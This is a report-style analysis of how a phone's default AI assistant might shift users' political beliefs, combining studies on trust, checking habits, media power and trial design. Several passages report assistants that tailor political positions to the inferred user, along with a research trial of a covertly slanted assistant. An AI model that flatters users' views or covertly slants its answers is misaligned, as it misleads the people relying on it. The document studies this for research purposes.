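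A fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones and gave everyone feedback. Across all conversations, people accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI already had a clear lead in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI, it persuaded 83% in the first conversation and 90% after four conversations in which it had been correct, though this increase could be due to chance.

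Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see errors. A good record may still help a little. The first conversations included more true claims than the last ones, which made the starting success rate look high. In a fairer but unplanned comparison, success rose from 74% to 90%.

Feedback is common for some questions and rare for others. Nadia finds out at dinner if her assistant gave her a bad recipe, but she may never find out that its account of a carbon tax was slanted. A slanted default could therefore keep her trust for years, and its good recipes might make her more willing to believe it about taxes. These experiments didn't test whether a good record on one subject carries over to another. The AI in them was also trying to win every argument, which an ordinary assistant doesn't do.

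### Five days of asking for advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) followed 992 people who talked to an AI about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the AI. The first kept no memory from day to day, the second received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

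In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days passed, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. These measures rose by 0.08 to 0.19 SD per day. The SDs leave out lasting differences between people, so the increases would look smaller on the scale most studies use. Personalisation made no clear difference to how close people felt to the AI or how competent they found it, and at first it made them less willing to take its advice.

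The rises fit the idea that people trust a chatbot more as they get used to it, but they can't establish it, because no group went without a chatbot. People might have come to like the study itself, or found the later topics easier to discuss. The UBI experiment's four weeks of practice also had no comparison group, so the rise in trust during that period can't establish it either.

People can also come to see an assistant as more competent without relying on it more. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, students got no feedback and were no more likely to accept the AI's answers in later conversations than in earlier ones. Akbulut and colleagues' participants were not told whether the relationship advice was good, so their higher ratings may be weak evidence of its quality.

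By the end of the week, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking other people had fallen in the group without personalisation and in the group whose AI remembered earlier conversations. If this also happens with news and politics, an assistant could affect whom people turn to, even without criticising anyone. Whether it does is very uncertain, since these conversations were about relationships and took place over only five days.

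### Who checks the answers?

Someone who trusts an assistant can still check what it says. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong for half the questions. People could use any other source, and a button beside the chatbot opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

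Most of the 199 participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did; 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. They checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but checking varied most from person to person. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less, though the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected it.

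Links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. People who checked mostly found their own sources, which is reassuring if a slanted assistant might also choose slanted links. But people who visited more web pages weren't more accurate, while people who consulted other AI tools were. Using two assistants may therefore offer some protection, at least when the two disagree. This is another correlation, though, and careful people may be more likely to consult a second assistant.

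The chatbot's tone also affected agreement. Half the participants got a version that used emojis and friendly phrases, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who got a neutral version. A default assistant could become more influential when its maker gives it a friendlier tone, even if its answers contain the same facts.

People in this study earned extra money for correct answers and had a search button in front of them, so they probably checked more than they would at home. When the Reuters Institute asked people about their usual behaviour, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines.

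These figures understate how careful chatbot users are, because only 9% of people used chatbots for news in the countries where the survey asked about this. If 4% of everyone often clicks through, that is around 40% to 50% of chatbot users. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify something. People may exaggerate how often they check, but there is no sign that nearly all chatbot users simply accept the answer.

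If checking an assistant's answers is a personal habit, the average effect of a slanted default could hide large differences between people. Someone who always looks things up elsewhere might hardly be affected, while someone who never does would be fully exposed to the slant.

### Most people settle into a routine

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Across all users, the assistant's role seemed to be changing. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, while more complex research rose from 13% to 19% and writing requests from 6% to 12%.

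Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users from what was probably their first conversation and found that most barely changed how they used it. The overall trend came from new users, who arrived with different habits, rather than from people learning to do more with it. People who went on to use Copilot heavily had also asked for different things from the beginning.

Individual Copilot users did change in one way: they brought it about 10% to 30% fewer different tasks and subjects in the last quarter of the days they used it than in the first. Perhaps they found a few things it did well and stuck to them. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, because light and moderate users in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations tried more things over time. That collection identifies people only by their IP addresses, though, so it tracks individuals less reliably.

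The way people word their requests may settle even sooner. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that, across a very large number of real conversations, users' phrasing took shape within three to five sessions, and they then kept reusing the patterns they had tried early on.

So if Nadia asks her assistant only for recipes in the first month, she probably won't ask it about elections a year later. That would limit how much a default could affect her politics. It also suggests that encouraging people to ask about the news in their first few days, for example with sample questions on a welcome screen, could have a lasting effect. Neither study tested this, and an average can stay the same even when people change in opposite directions.

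### The question shapes the answer

The questions people ask can also affect what they learn. If Nadia is worried about nuclear power, she may ask about its dangers, while Tom asks about its benefits. Both could get accurate answers and become more convinced of what they already thought. Leung and Urminsky (2025) call this the narrow search effect in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. Price (2025), in *Journal Article*, reports that their evidence comes from 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

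The effect also appeared with ChatGPT. Tulane University, where Leung works, reports that ChatGPT's answers often briefly mentioned opposing views, but people's beliefs still moved in the direction of their original question. Adding a sentence about the other side at the end of an answer may not do much to prevent this.

Leung and Urminsky tried encouraging people to search more widely or consider other perspectives, but this had little effect. Changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader results worked better, even when the question was narrow. People rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant as the usual ones, according to Scientific American.

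So the breadth of a default assistant's answers could matter as well as their slant. Suppose assistant A answers exactly what people ask and assistant B always adds the other side. Neither leans left or right, but Nadia and Tom might move further apart if both use A and closer together if both use B. A survey that compared only the average opinions of A's and B's users could miss this, because Nadia's and Tom's changes would cancel out.

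### Can an assistant change what people ask next?

A conversation with an assistant offers more chances to influence the user's next question than a page of search results does. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who used chatbots for news asked follow-up questions, making this the most common use. A third asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was, so its answers can directly influence which sources they trust.

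The best experimental evidence on this question concerns what people tell an assistant. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information people shared in each conversation. The number rose in every group, but faster when the AI could remember earlier conversations. People didn't report feeling that they had opened up more, so they may not have noticed the difference. An assistant's design can apparently change what people say to it, though this doesn't show that it can steer them towards politics.

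Suggested questions would be a more direct way to do that. In the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues added economic questions to the home page, which may have helped bring the subject up more often, but everyone got them, and they changed the daily news digest at the same time. A proper test would show the suggestions to a random half of users and record what they asked over the following weeks.

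### How a default can outlast itself

The clearest evidence that a default can have lasting effects comes from social media. X, formerly Twitter, has two feeds. The default feed uses an algorithm to choose posts, including many from accounts the user doesn't follow. The other shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in summer 2023 and paid them to stay on it.

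About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the assignment could turn the algorithm on for them and off for the rest. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer posts from news organisations.

| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
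| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Do not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but it didn't change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. Turning it off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect of turning it off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

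Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed help explain the difference. Someone who discovers a conservative activist through the algorithm can follow that person and keep seeing their posts on either feed. Even on the chronological feed, people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not.

This can't be the whole explanation, because few people in the experiment started following a conservative account. Some opinions may have lasted once people had formed them. The two columns of the table also describe different people, since the researchers didn't turn the algorithm on and then off for the same group. Those on the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast, but the researchers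 acknowledge that personality could still explain some of it.

If the result holds for assistants, removing a slanted default wouldn't necessarily undo its influence. Comparing people who keep an assistant with people who give it up could then make the assistant look harmless, even if it had changed both groups' opinions years earlier.

### What would stay behind after an assistant?

Whether an assistant has any equivalent of followed accounts is still conjecture, but memory is the most obvious candidate. Suppose A gives slanted answers for a year and saves a note that Nadia is sceptical of nuclear power. An update then removes the slant, but A keeps the note and continues to tailor its answers to it. Saved instructions or a daily news digest built around certain outlets could have the same effect.

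The limited evidence on memory doesn't suggest that it has a large effect in the short run. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, memory didn't make people feel closer to the AI or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test about uses for a household object. People accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. The experiment lasted five days, which may also be too short for memory to make much difference.

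Memory could have a stronger effect by keeping people with the same assistant. Zou argues that conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files make an assistant harder to leave, though she didn't test how many people stay for that reason. If Nadia does switch to B, A's notes about her normally won't transfer. But some assistants, including the one in the UBI experiment, let people import a summary of their preferences, so a summary written by A could influence B's answers.

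A user who switches from assistant A to assistant B would keep her habits. If she has learned to ask narrow questions or stopped checking the answers, she may do the same with B. That would be a lasting effect of A, but it would expose her to B's slant rather than A's.

The new sources an assistant introduces may be the closest match to the accounts people followed on X. If assistant A introduces Nadia to a newsletter and she subscribes, she will keep receiving it whichever assistant she uses. The students in Beijing kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, so people can continue to choose a source that someone else first led them to read.

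## What size of effect do these studies predict for an assistant default?

A default assistant that quietly favoured one side of an issue would probably move the average opinion of the people given it by about 0.01 SD in two months. If it argued openly for that side, the effect could be ten times as large. Nobody has measured either effect. These are this reference's own rough estimates, made by combining results from separate experiments. Two other calculations, one based on cable news and one on the number of news sources people use, also suggest small effects while chatbots remain a minor source of news.

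### From the default to the opinion

The most direct estimate multiplies the effect of a default on use by the effect of use on opinion. In the search experiment, 81% of one group accepted a new default, and Allcott and colleagues found that they still did 46% of their searches on it two months later. Multiplying the two gives 37 points of extra use. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, a secretly slanted assistant moved opinions by 0.034 SD. The effect of the default would then be

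$$0.81 \times 0.46 \times 0.034 \approx 0.013 \text{ SD}$$

A shift that small would move someone with the median opinion past one person in 200. Velez and colleagues compare their 0.034 SD effect with the effect of campaign adverts on how people feel about a candidate. By that comparison, the default would have a little over a third of an advert's effect. Counting only the uncertainty in the trial's confidence interval, the estimate ranges from zero to about 0.026 SD.

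The calculation assumes that:

- Default assistants keep their users as well as default search engines do. Most assistant users have already tried a rival, which should weaken the default. On the other hand, Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop browsers, and they warn that switching could be harder on phones.
- The $10 payment made no difference, although nobody pays phone buyers to try the default.
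- Influence is proportional to use. The 46% is a share of searches, so someone who takes half their questions elsewhere gets half the effect.
- The people a default wins over respond like the participants in the trial, who earned money for having at least ten conversations a week.
- The assistant they would otherwise have used has no slant on the issue. If it leaned equally far the other way, the gap between the two groups would double. If it leaned the same way, the gap would vanish.
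- The assistant argues against each person's existing view, as it did in the trial.

The last assumption makes the estimate too high for a company that would push all its users toward the same view. About 60% of the slanted group already supported universal basic income (UBI) before the trial. If an assistant that favoured UBI had no effect on those people and moved everyone else by 0.057 SD, as it moved opponents in the trial, the average effect on users would fall from 0.034 to 0.023 SD. The effect of the default would fall to just under 0.01 SD.

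If everyone who used the assistant because it was the default had one conversation in which it argued openly, the effect would be larger. Such a conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD in the trial, so the default would move the average by about 0.13 SD, or 8 points in the researchers' hypothetical referendum. That would be a very large effect for a phone setting, but people would notice the attempt. Participants rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than a separate group rated a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic. For the slanted assistant, the difference was only 0.13 SD.

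Velez and colleagues also wrote openly persuasive replies to real user messages and scored them with a program that predicts which replies people prefer. The slanted assistant's own replies scored higher in 67% of cases. A company that wanted the 0.13 SD effect would probably have to make its assistant worse at what people use it for.

### Half a minute against twenty

Cable news allows a second estimate, based on how much slanted material people take in. The slanted assistant brought up UBI in about 2.2 conversations per person, with a median of 54 words on the subject each time. That is around 120 words over eight weeks, which takes half a minute to read at 240 words a minute. The better channel position that Martin and Yurukoglu studied gave Fox News an extra 2.5 minutes a week, or 20 minutes over eight weeks, and raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points. If persuasion depended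 only on time, the assistant would have moved votes by

$$0.3 \times \frac{0.5}{20} = 0.0075 \text{ points}$$

That is less than one voter in ten thousand.

Scaling by time badly underestimates the effect in a case where we know the answer. In the open conversations, the sentences that named UBI came to about 212 words, or just under a minute of reading. The formula predicts an effect of 0.013 points for that much reading, but the actual effect was 21 points. Even if we count the whole conversation as ten minutes, the formula predicts only 0.15 points.

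The mismatch has several causes. A minute of Fox may be about the weather or an advert, while all 212 words were about UBI. Most people had also thought much less about UBI than about which party to vote for. The conversation took place minutes before the survey, whereas the extra viewing had been going on for years by the 2008 election. Those years also make the mismatch larger, because the true dose of Fox was far more than 20 minutes. Finally, the first few arguments someone hears on a subject probably have more effect than later ones.

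The comparison is more useful for an assistant with a general political lean than for one that promotes a single cause. By Anthropic's broad definition, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 0.6 such conversations. If each answer is 300 words long, which is a guess, that person reads political material for about 45 seconds a week. Scaling the cable estimate to that amount of reading gives an effect of 0.09 points on the vote among users. If the default raises use by 37 points, the average effect across everyone given it is about 0.03 points.

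By the same calculation, someone who asks only two political questions a week spends about as much time reading the answers as the better channel position added to the average household's Fox viewing. The cable estimate suggests that a slanted assistant could affect such people about as much as a better channel number did, if its answers were as one-sided as Fox.

### How much of people's attention does an assistant get?

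The third estimate starts from the other sources people use. The economist Andrea Prat proposed measuring a source by its attention share, which is its share of each person's news sources, averaged over the population. If someone gets news from four places, each has a quarter of that person's attention. In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat give the example of two television channels that each reach a third of voters. One channel's viewers follow nothing else, so its attention share is a third. The other's viewers also read a newspaper, so its share is a sixth.

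To turn attention into influence, Kennedy and Prat imagine the worst case. A source with attention share $a$ backs one candidate, and its audience believes everything it reports. The rival would have won a share $s$ of the vote with fair coverage and now gets only $(1-a)s$. The source can force a draw as long as this is no more than half, so the largest $s$ it can overcome is $\frac{1}{2(1-a)}$. The rival's lead would have been $2s - 1$, which gives the media power index:

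$$\text{power} = \frac{1}{1-a} - 1 = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The channel with a third of all attention has a power of one half, so it could turn a 75–25 defeat into a draw. The channel with a sixth of all attention could turn at most a 60–40 defeat into a draw.

Few people believe everything they read, so Kennedy and Prat also give a version in which only a share $v$ of voters are naive, meaning that they take the news at face value:

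$$\text{power} = \frac{va}{1-va}$$

They cite persuasion rates of 6% to 20% from earlier studies as a rough guide to how many people that might be. The table uses 10%. Its first three rows come from their analysis of a 2017 survey, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Source | Share of people it reaches | Attention share | Power if everyone is naive | Power if 10% are naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
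| BBC (Britain) | 79% | 25% | 34% | 2.6% |
| News Corp, including Fox News (US) | 46% | 10% | 12% | 1.1% |
| Facebook (US) | 52% | 6% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Chatbots, as one of four sources | 10% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| One assistant, as the only source | 30% | 30% | 43% | 3.1% |

The fourth row is close to the present, since about 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week. It treats all chatbots as one source, which makes sense only if they lean the same way or one company controls them all. It also overstates chatbots' share of attention because the index gives equal weight to every source a person uses, so asking a chatbot one question counts as much as watching the news every evening. People in the 2017 survey used about seven sources a week on average, not four, which would reduce chatbots' attention share to 1.4%.

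A default accounts for only part of an assistant's power. If it raises use by 37 points, it shifts 0.37 × 2.5%, or 0.9%, of all attention from one assistant to another. With 10% of voters naive, that could close a gap of about 0.09 points between two candidates by moving about 0.05% of the vote. The cable estimate was 0.03 points. The two estimates are close partly by luck, because the 300-word answer length and the 10% naive share are both guesses.

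The figure jumps from 2.6% to 43% because there are three times as many users and none of them has another source. In the index, one person who relies entirely on an assistant counts as much as ten people who use it alongside nine other sources. Prat notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* that older people, low earners and people who didn't go to college tend to use fewer sources. If they start asking a default assistant about the news, it could influence them much more than these averages suggest. Only about 1% of people now call AI their main source of news, so the bottom row describes a possible future.

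A source's audience also matters, because a source used mainly by committed supporters can't swing many votes. When Kennedy and Prat counted only people who described themselves as centrists, News Corp's power fell from 12% to 8%, while Facebook's rose slightly. People don't usually buy a phone for political reasons, so a default assistant might have an audience more like Facebook's than Fox's.

### Where the comparison with media breaks down

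Prat is wary of applying attention shares to personalised platforms. A newspaper's editors choose its stories, and anyone can read the result. What people see on Facebook depends on their own choices, their friends and a secret algorithm. An assistant is even more personalised, because it writes a new answer for each person.

This is a problem for the power index, which assumes that a source pushes everyone in the same direction. In the audit with scripted users, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, GPT took a position on abortion and adjusted it to suit whoever was asking. An assistant like that could make both sides more confident in their views without switching any votes between candidates. Its power would be zero by Prat's definition, even though it had changed what many people think.

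The audit also suggests that companies decide how far their assistants go along with users on politics. Every system tended to agree with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of the six kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users but almost nobody else. Grok adapted its answers about gun control to users who had never mentioned the subject, apparently by inferring their position from their other views.

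An assistant also has less control than a broadcaster over what people hear about, so in that respect estimates based on media are probably too high.

These predictions may be too low in another respect, because one assistant covers every subject. Kennedy and Prat's survey counted news sources, but people can pick up political ideas from an assistant while getting help with a tax return or an essay on housing. In Anthropic's September figures, the broad category of politics and social issues was about eleven times as large as the category of elections and voting. An attention share based only on news would miss most of this exposure to political ideas.

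### Do the assistants lean the same way?

The choice of default can change opinions only if assistants differ. Most measurements from 2026 find that they lean in the same direction, though not equally far. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) looked at which arguments eight models included in open-ended answers, which they put first, and which they developed most. By all three measures, all eight leaned left on economic questions and libertarian on social ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened about 60% of its answers on economics with a left-leaning argument, compared with 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52% for Grok 4.

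*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three different tests but moved strongly to the right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. Rightward shifts were about eight times as large as leftward ones, and the models that started furthest left shifted most. So a standard test may overstate the slant that a conservative user would see, and it may be more accurate for liberals, who would mostly read answers they already agree with.

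Grok is the hardest model to place politically. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that some evaluations found it left-leaning, like most models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model among eight. These results may differ partly because Grok has changed between releases. In the Swedish election study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions. Grok differed from them on several questions about migration, crime and gender, while GPT differed mainly by being more neutral.

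When assistants lean alike, the default has less effect. Suppose A leans as far as the slanted assistant in the trial, and B leans 80% as far in the same direction. Only the remaining 20% can make Nadia's beliefs differ from Tom's, so the effect of the default falls from 0.013 to about 0.003 SD. Both people's beliefs could still shift by several times that amount compared with those of a neighbour who uses no assistant. If Nadia's phone came with Gemini and Tom's with ChatGPT, having an assistant might matter more than which one it is. A phone with Grok would better test whether the choice matters.

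The shared lean isn't inevitable. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, people rated answers that gave one short paragraph to each side of an issue. Approval from the two sides differed by less than five percentage points on average, and people liked these answers nearly as much as answers that agreed with them. If that holds in everyday use, a company could make its default more balanced without annoying many people.

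### Do they use the same sources?

Assistants also influence which news organisations people read. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, studied the visits that five AI services sent to 8,082 news and information sites. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of each site's percentage share of visits, so a score of 10,000 means one site gets every visit. In 2025, ordinary search scored 57, Grok scored 166, and Perplexity, an AI search service, scored 475. Visits split equally among about 175, 60 and 21 sites, respectively, would give the same scores.

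The AI services sent people to fewer sources, but most of the services sent them to sites that leaned about as far left, on average, as those people reached through ordinary search. On a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), the sites reached through search averaged −0.43, and the averages for ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity were all between −0.41 and −0.48. Claude's average was further left, at −0.72, but the difference is still small on a 20-point scale. The AI services also sent people to more reliable sites on average, and a larger share of their visits went to academic journals. These figures cover only the links people clicked, and most people who read an AI answer don't click on any, so the figures don't measure whether the answers themselves lean left.

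Politically similar assistants can still rely on different outlets. For IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a British think tank put 100 news questions to four AI tools:

| Tool | Answers that used the BBC | Answers that used the *Guardian* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini | 0% | 53% |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | Not given |
| Perplexity | 36% | Not given |

Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, so even two defaults from one company can give people different news. The test was small, and Google produced an overview for only 61 of the questions. Still, a gap between zero and half is too large to be chance. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, while the *Guardian* has a licensing deal with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI.

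An assistant's sources can change without anyone at the company deciding to change them, because websites can block it. By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites that Zhou and colleagues followed had at some point blocked ChatGPT from fetching their pages, compared with 484 for Claude. Most of these were reliable outlets in the centre or on the centre-left, so the sites still open to ChatGPT were less reliable on average and further to the right. Sites that blocked Perplexity lost almost half the visits it had been sending them.

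In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen used IPPR's data to calculate that a few brands dominate AI answers far more than they dominated any of the main routes to online news in Britain in 2017. He warns that the older figures mostly track real users while the newer ones come from test questions, so they aren't directly comparable. But Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real visits.

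In Prat's index, following several sources is one of the main protections against the influence of any one of them, but the index treats each source as independent. The protection is weaker when assistants draw on the same few outlets. Someone who reads the *Guardian* and asks both ChatGPT and Gemini about the news appears to have three sources, but has closer to one if both assistants mostly summarise the *Guardian*.

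### What would make the effect smaller or larger?

The 0.013 SD could easily be too high for the defaults people have today. Nobody appears to have told ChatGPT or Gemini to argue for a policy whenever it can, as the researchers told their assistant. If a default raises use by only 10 points, because people already have a favourite assistant, and the two assistants differ by only a fifth of the slant in the trial, the estimate falls to

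$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.034 \approx 0.0007 \text{ SD}$$

Suspicion could reduce the effect further, as it did when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about political bias. They told Republicans, among other things, that OpenAI's chief executive had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. People who learn such facts from the news may become warier too.

The case for a larger effect depends on a company slanting its answers to questions people actually ask. In the smaller trial by Velez and colleagues, a one-sided account of social media moved opinions by 0.17 SD, although that result could be chance. If everyone asked about such a subject, a default that raised use by 37 points would move the average opinion by 0.06 SD, almost five times the main estimate. A company would also push everyone the same way, so even a small effect could matter in a close vote. The main estimate would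 shift the imaginary referendum by roughly 0.4 points.

I find the smaller figures more convincing for ordinary political issues today, because the main assistants are similar and few conversations are about politics. The larger figures are more plausible for a new subject, when people have no settled opinion and ask their assistant to explain it.

Duration of use could change the answer more than any of this, since people keep an assistant for years. If the 0.013 SD effect fades as quickly as the British chatbot experiments suggest, with each month leaving 40% of what was there before, about a sixth would remain after two months. The effect of an assistant that kept the same slant for years would then level off at around 0.015 SD. If instead the 40% left after the first month never fades, and every further eight weeks adds the same lasting amount, the total would be 0.17 SD after five years.

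The second assumption probably predicts too large an effect, because people who have already changed their minds have less room to change them further. But both assumptions predict the same effect after eight weeks, so we can't tell from the trial which is more accurate.

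## How could the effect of an assistant default be measured directly?

The most direct test would be to randomly assign different commercial assistants to otherwise identical phones and follow the owners for a year. About 40,000 people would have to complete the study to reliably detect an effect as small as the predicted 0.013 SD. New rules in the EU and Britain could provide cheaper natural experiments, but the rules will probably change too few people's assistants for researchers to learn much about the effect on beliefs.

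### A trial with real assistants

Researchers could recruit people who are about to set up a new phone and randomly assign whether the power button and voice command open Gemini or an assistant with different politics, such as Grok. Participants could switch assistants at any time. The researchers would pay them to answer surveys but not to use an assistant. Velez and colleagues paid people to use an assistant weekly, which made sense for testing the effect of an assistant's slant but would hide how much a default changes use.

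A third group could get phones whose button opens an ordinary search engine. Comparing this group with the other two would reveal any effect that the two assistants share, but the study would need roughly 20,000 more people.

Velez and colleagues sorted participants into blocks of 20 with similar opinions of UBI, trust in the assistant and habits of use, then randomised within each block. A default trial should also match people on the assistants they already use, because a default probably has little effect on someone who strongly prefers one assistant.

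A one-year trial of 40,000 people could show whether small effects add up. The predicted effect after a year is about 0.015 SD if effects fade quickly and about 0.04 SD if they are partly permanent.

### Recording each step

| Step | What to record | Where the record would come from |
|---|---|---|
| The default changes use | Every assistant a person opens, and any change of default | A small program on the phone |
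| People ask about a subject | The topics of their questions | Chat histories that participants agree to share |
| The answers differ | What each assistant replies to the same questions | Test accounts, every week |
| Beliefs change | Facts, political opinions, and trust in the assistant and other sources | Surveys at the start and after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months |
| The change lasts | The same survey questions | Another survey three months after swapping the default for a random half of each group |

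The questions people ask are the hardest part to record. Velez and colleagues ran their own platform, so they could search every conversation. They counted a conversation as about the midterms if the participant's own messages contained terms such as "early voting" or the names of candidates. A common surname counted only alongside an election word, and they excluded prompts the app wrote. A trial of default assistants should count such prompts separately, since suggested questions are one way a default could change what people ask.

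Researchers could compare two commercial assistants, A and B, using the method Velez and colleagues used to generate new replies to real messages. If Nadia asks A whether nuclear power is safe, researchers could send her question to B as well, then ask people to rate how much the two answers differ without telling them which assistant wrote which. If the answers were nearly identical, that would explain why the default had no effect on beliefs.

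Surveys can also change what they measure. Someone who has to give an opinion on nuclear power every few months may start asking the assistant about it. A random subset of each group should therefore answer the belief questions only at the beginning and end of the study.

### Why it would take 40,000 people

The estimate from Velez and colleagues had a standard error of 0.018 SD, with 2,566 people answering the final survey. (The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance.) Researchers usually want 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the effect then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error. For an effect of 0.013 SD, that requires a standard error of

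$$\frac{0.013}{2.8} \approx 0.0046 \text{ SD}$$

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the trial needs

$$2{,}566 \times \left(\frac{0.018}{0.0046}\right)^2 \approx 39{,}000 \text{ people}$$

The required sample includes only people who answer the final survey. In the eight-week trial, 81% did, so a default trial with the same response rate would have to start with about 48,000 people.

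Recruiting 48,000 participants would be harder than paying them. Velez and colleagues paid $2 for an ordinary survey and $10 for the final one, and at those rates the surveys would cost about $1 million. But they sent nearly five million emails and got only 3,160 people to randomise. Finding 48,000 at that rate would take about 75 million emails, almost six times the number of voters with an email address on file in their three states. The trial would probably need a phone maker, a mobile network or a large survey company as a partner.

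The figure of 40,000 also depends on knowing people's earlier opinions. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's view of UBI, which removed most of the variation between people. With only the final survey, the same number of people would give a standard error of about 0.04 SD, and the default trial would need nearly 200,000 participants. Earlier answers may predict opinions less well after a year than after eight weeks, in which case 40,000 would be too few.

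### Factual questions would need fewer people

A trial could be much smaller if researchers asked participants about facts on which the two assistants give different answers. One answer rarely changes someone's politics, but a person who asks how a new tax rule works may accept the reply.

Suppose A and B explain that rule differently, and that without an assistant, people would be evenly split between the two explanations. One person in ten asks about it, and half of those still believe the answer when the survey comes. If the default changes use by 37 points, as in the earlier prediction, the share of people giving A's explanation would differ between the groups by

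$$0.37 \times 0.10 \times 0.5 \approx 1.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Detecting this with one question would take about 23,000 people, even without adjusting for their earlier answers. Averaging answers to 20 such questions would cut that to about 3,300, if people's answers to different questions are only weakly related (a correlation of 0.1). A single opinion question, also without adjusting for earlier answers, would need about eight times the original 23,000.

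To find questions that the two assistants answer differently, researchers would have to test both before the trial, and they would have to publish the list in advance. Because the questions would be chosen for disagreement, the result would be close to the largest effect a default could have on knowledge, not a typical one. In many cases one assistant would be wrong, so the trial would partly measure the effect of errors instead of slant.

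Participants might also ask their phones for the answers during the survey. To address this, researchers could encourage a random half to look things up and give the rest a short time limit. Answers from the first group would show what a default tells people when a question comes up, and answers from the second would show what they remember without it.

### Europe opens Android to rival assistants

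Governments are changing the rules for defaults, so researchers might not need to assign defaults themselves. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued an order giving rival assistants equal access to 11 Android features, such as opening an assistant by holding the home button.

| Deadline | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying rivals that want the most sensitive features |
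| May 1, 2027 | Publish final terms and begin accepting applications |
| August 1, 2027 | Open the features, in Android 18 |
| August 1, 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own names at once, in Android 19 |

Five features, including one that lets an assistant operate other apps by itself, may require certification. The Commission says independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, with a decision within four weeks of an application. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this gives Google back some discretion that an earlier draft had taken away.

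Google is challenging this order, and another on sharing search data, before the EU's General Court. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks.

Researchers could compare Android owners in the EU with those in a country outside it, such as Switzerland, before and after August 2027. If phone makers release Android 18 at different times, researchers could also compare people in the same country who get it early with those who get it late.

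The order doesn't change anyone's default, which weakens both comparisons. Phone makers can still choose the default, and people who want a rival still have to install one. Google also has to give rivals the features even when they aren't the default, so the default may come to matter less.

Other changes could be mistaken for effects of the order. Android 18 will presumably bring other new features, and people with newer phones differ from those with older ones. Google could also open the same features worldwide, which would remove the comparison group. Rivals may pass certification at different times, and the court could overturn the order.

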